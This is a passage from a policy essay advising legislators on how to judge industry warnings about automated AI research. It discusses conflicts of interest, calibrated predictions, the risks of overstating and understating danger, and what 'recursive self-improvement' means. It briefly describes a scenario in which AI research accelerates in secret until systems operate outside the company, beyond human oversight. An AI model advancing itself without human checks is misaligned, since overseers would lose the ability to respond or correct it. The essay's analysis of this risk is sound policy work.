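Companies that profit from automated research employ the people who know most about it. Outsiders often cannot check what these employees say, as METR's redacted report on Anthropic showed. Toner and colleagues note that companies may choose what to share to support a story that attracts investment.

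Critics suspect that some warnings are advertising, because a company that says its product may soon do the work of its own scientists is also saying that the product is valuable. Salvaggio notes that METR's report appeared shortly before Anthropic's planned share offering, at a target valuation of $1.4 trillion. If news of faster progress raised that valuation by 1%, the increase would be $14 billion. Salvaggio also describes METR as close to the industry it monitors, although METR took no payment for the assessment.

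There are good replies to this charge. Toner and colleagues report that private conversations, including some at the workshop, confirmed that company researchers use AI heavily in their work. One employee described using internal tools to make about a thousand training environments, far more than one person could build alone. Staff have less reason to advertise in a closed meeting, though outsiders cannot check these anecdotes either. People without shares in the companies make similar arguments. The September paper by Chan and colleagues has 22 authors, only four of whom list OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft as an affiliation. The others, who include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, can vouch for the reasoning but not for company data they have never seen.

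Financial interests can also push companies to understate the danger. A company may want to tell investors that its research is accelerating while assuring regulators that everything is under control. Legislators could compare the two accounts and ask the company about any differences.

Legislators may also suspect that leading companies want rules that only they can afford to follow. This can be true even when the danger is real, so examining the proposed rule is more useful than guessing at motives. A legislator can ask whether the rule would restrict the company that proposed it, whether it exempts small developers, and what it leaves out. For example, OpenAI's June proposal is unclear about its coverage of internal models.

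A researcher who cannot publish the evidence can still publish a prediction based on it. Someone who has seen a company's internal data might predict how much its public models will improve over the next year, and anyone could later check the result. One correct prediction could be luck, but if a researcher gives each of 20 events a 30% chance and about six of them happen, legislators have some reason to trust the researcher's next 30% estimate.

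Legislators can also ask companies for information directly, and some workshop participants with government experience said that companies were willing to share it informally. Toner and colleagues warn that strict legal duties could make companies more guarded by giving their lawyers more say over what they release. This is a reason to write reporting rules carefully, but informal sharing is a poor substitute for them because a company can stop sharing when the news gets worse.

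### Overstating and understating

A researcher who exaggerates may get a quicker response from legislators but will find it harder to get another. According to Field and colleagues, AI already has a reputation for failing to deliver on massive promises. Exaggeration can also lead to bad rules. Several researchers they interviewed feared that limits set too early would block useful work and look foolish later.

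Even an accurate warning will often look like an exaggeration, because an event with a 30% chance of happening fails to happen seven times out of ten. A researcher should explain this when giving the warning, so that legislators don't take two years without the event as proof of a false alarm.

Understating a risk is less embarrassing than overstating it, but it could do more harm. Toner and colleagues describe a scenario in which research accelerates enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems start operating outside the company. Legislators who had waited for clear proof would then have almost no time to respond. For light, reversible measures such as reporting, missing a real danger therefore looks worse than acting on a false alarm. That argument is much weaker for burdensome measures, because acting on a false alarm would also do serious damage.

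### What "recursive self-improvement" means to a legislator

People use the term "recursive self-improvement" for at least three claims, and the evidence for them differs greatly, so readers can mistake an accurate statement for a stronger claim than the evidence supports. Amodei has written that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". Other people use the term for a loop that runs by itself, and Field and colleagues defined an intelligence explosion as a process that eventually "no longer requires human intervention". A legislator who has heard the term used that way could easily misunderstand Amodei's claim.

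| Claim | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI helps to build its successors | Strong: Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's measured research work in August |
| This makes AI progress faster | Moderate: METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI |
| Progress will keep accelerating without people | Weak: it rests on models and extrapolation, and no company has demonstrated it |

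The phrase "automated AI research" is duller, but it describes the first claim without implying the third. Researchers who want to make the third claim can state it openly and give it its own probability.

Wording matters even more in a law. Participants told Field and colleagues that "self-improvement" is hard to define, since even ordinary tools that optimise computer code could count. A ban on AI systems that improve AI systems might therefore cover work that companies have done safely for years. A rule based on how much of the research AI leads and how much people still check would be easier to apply.
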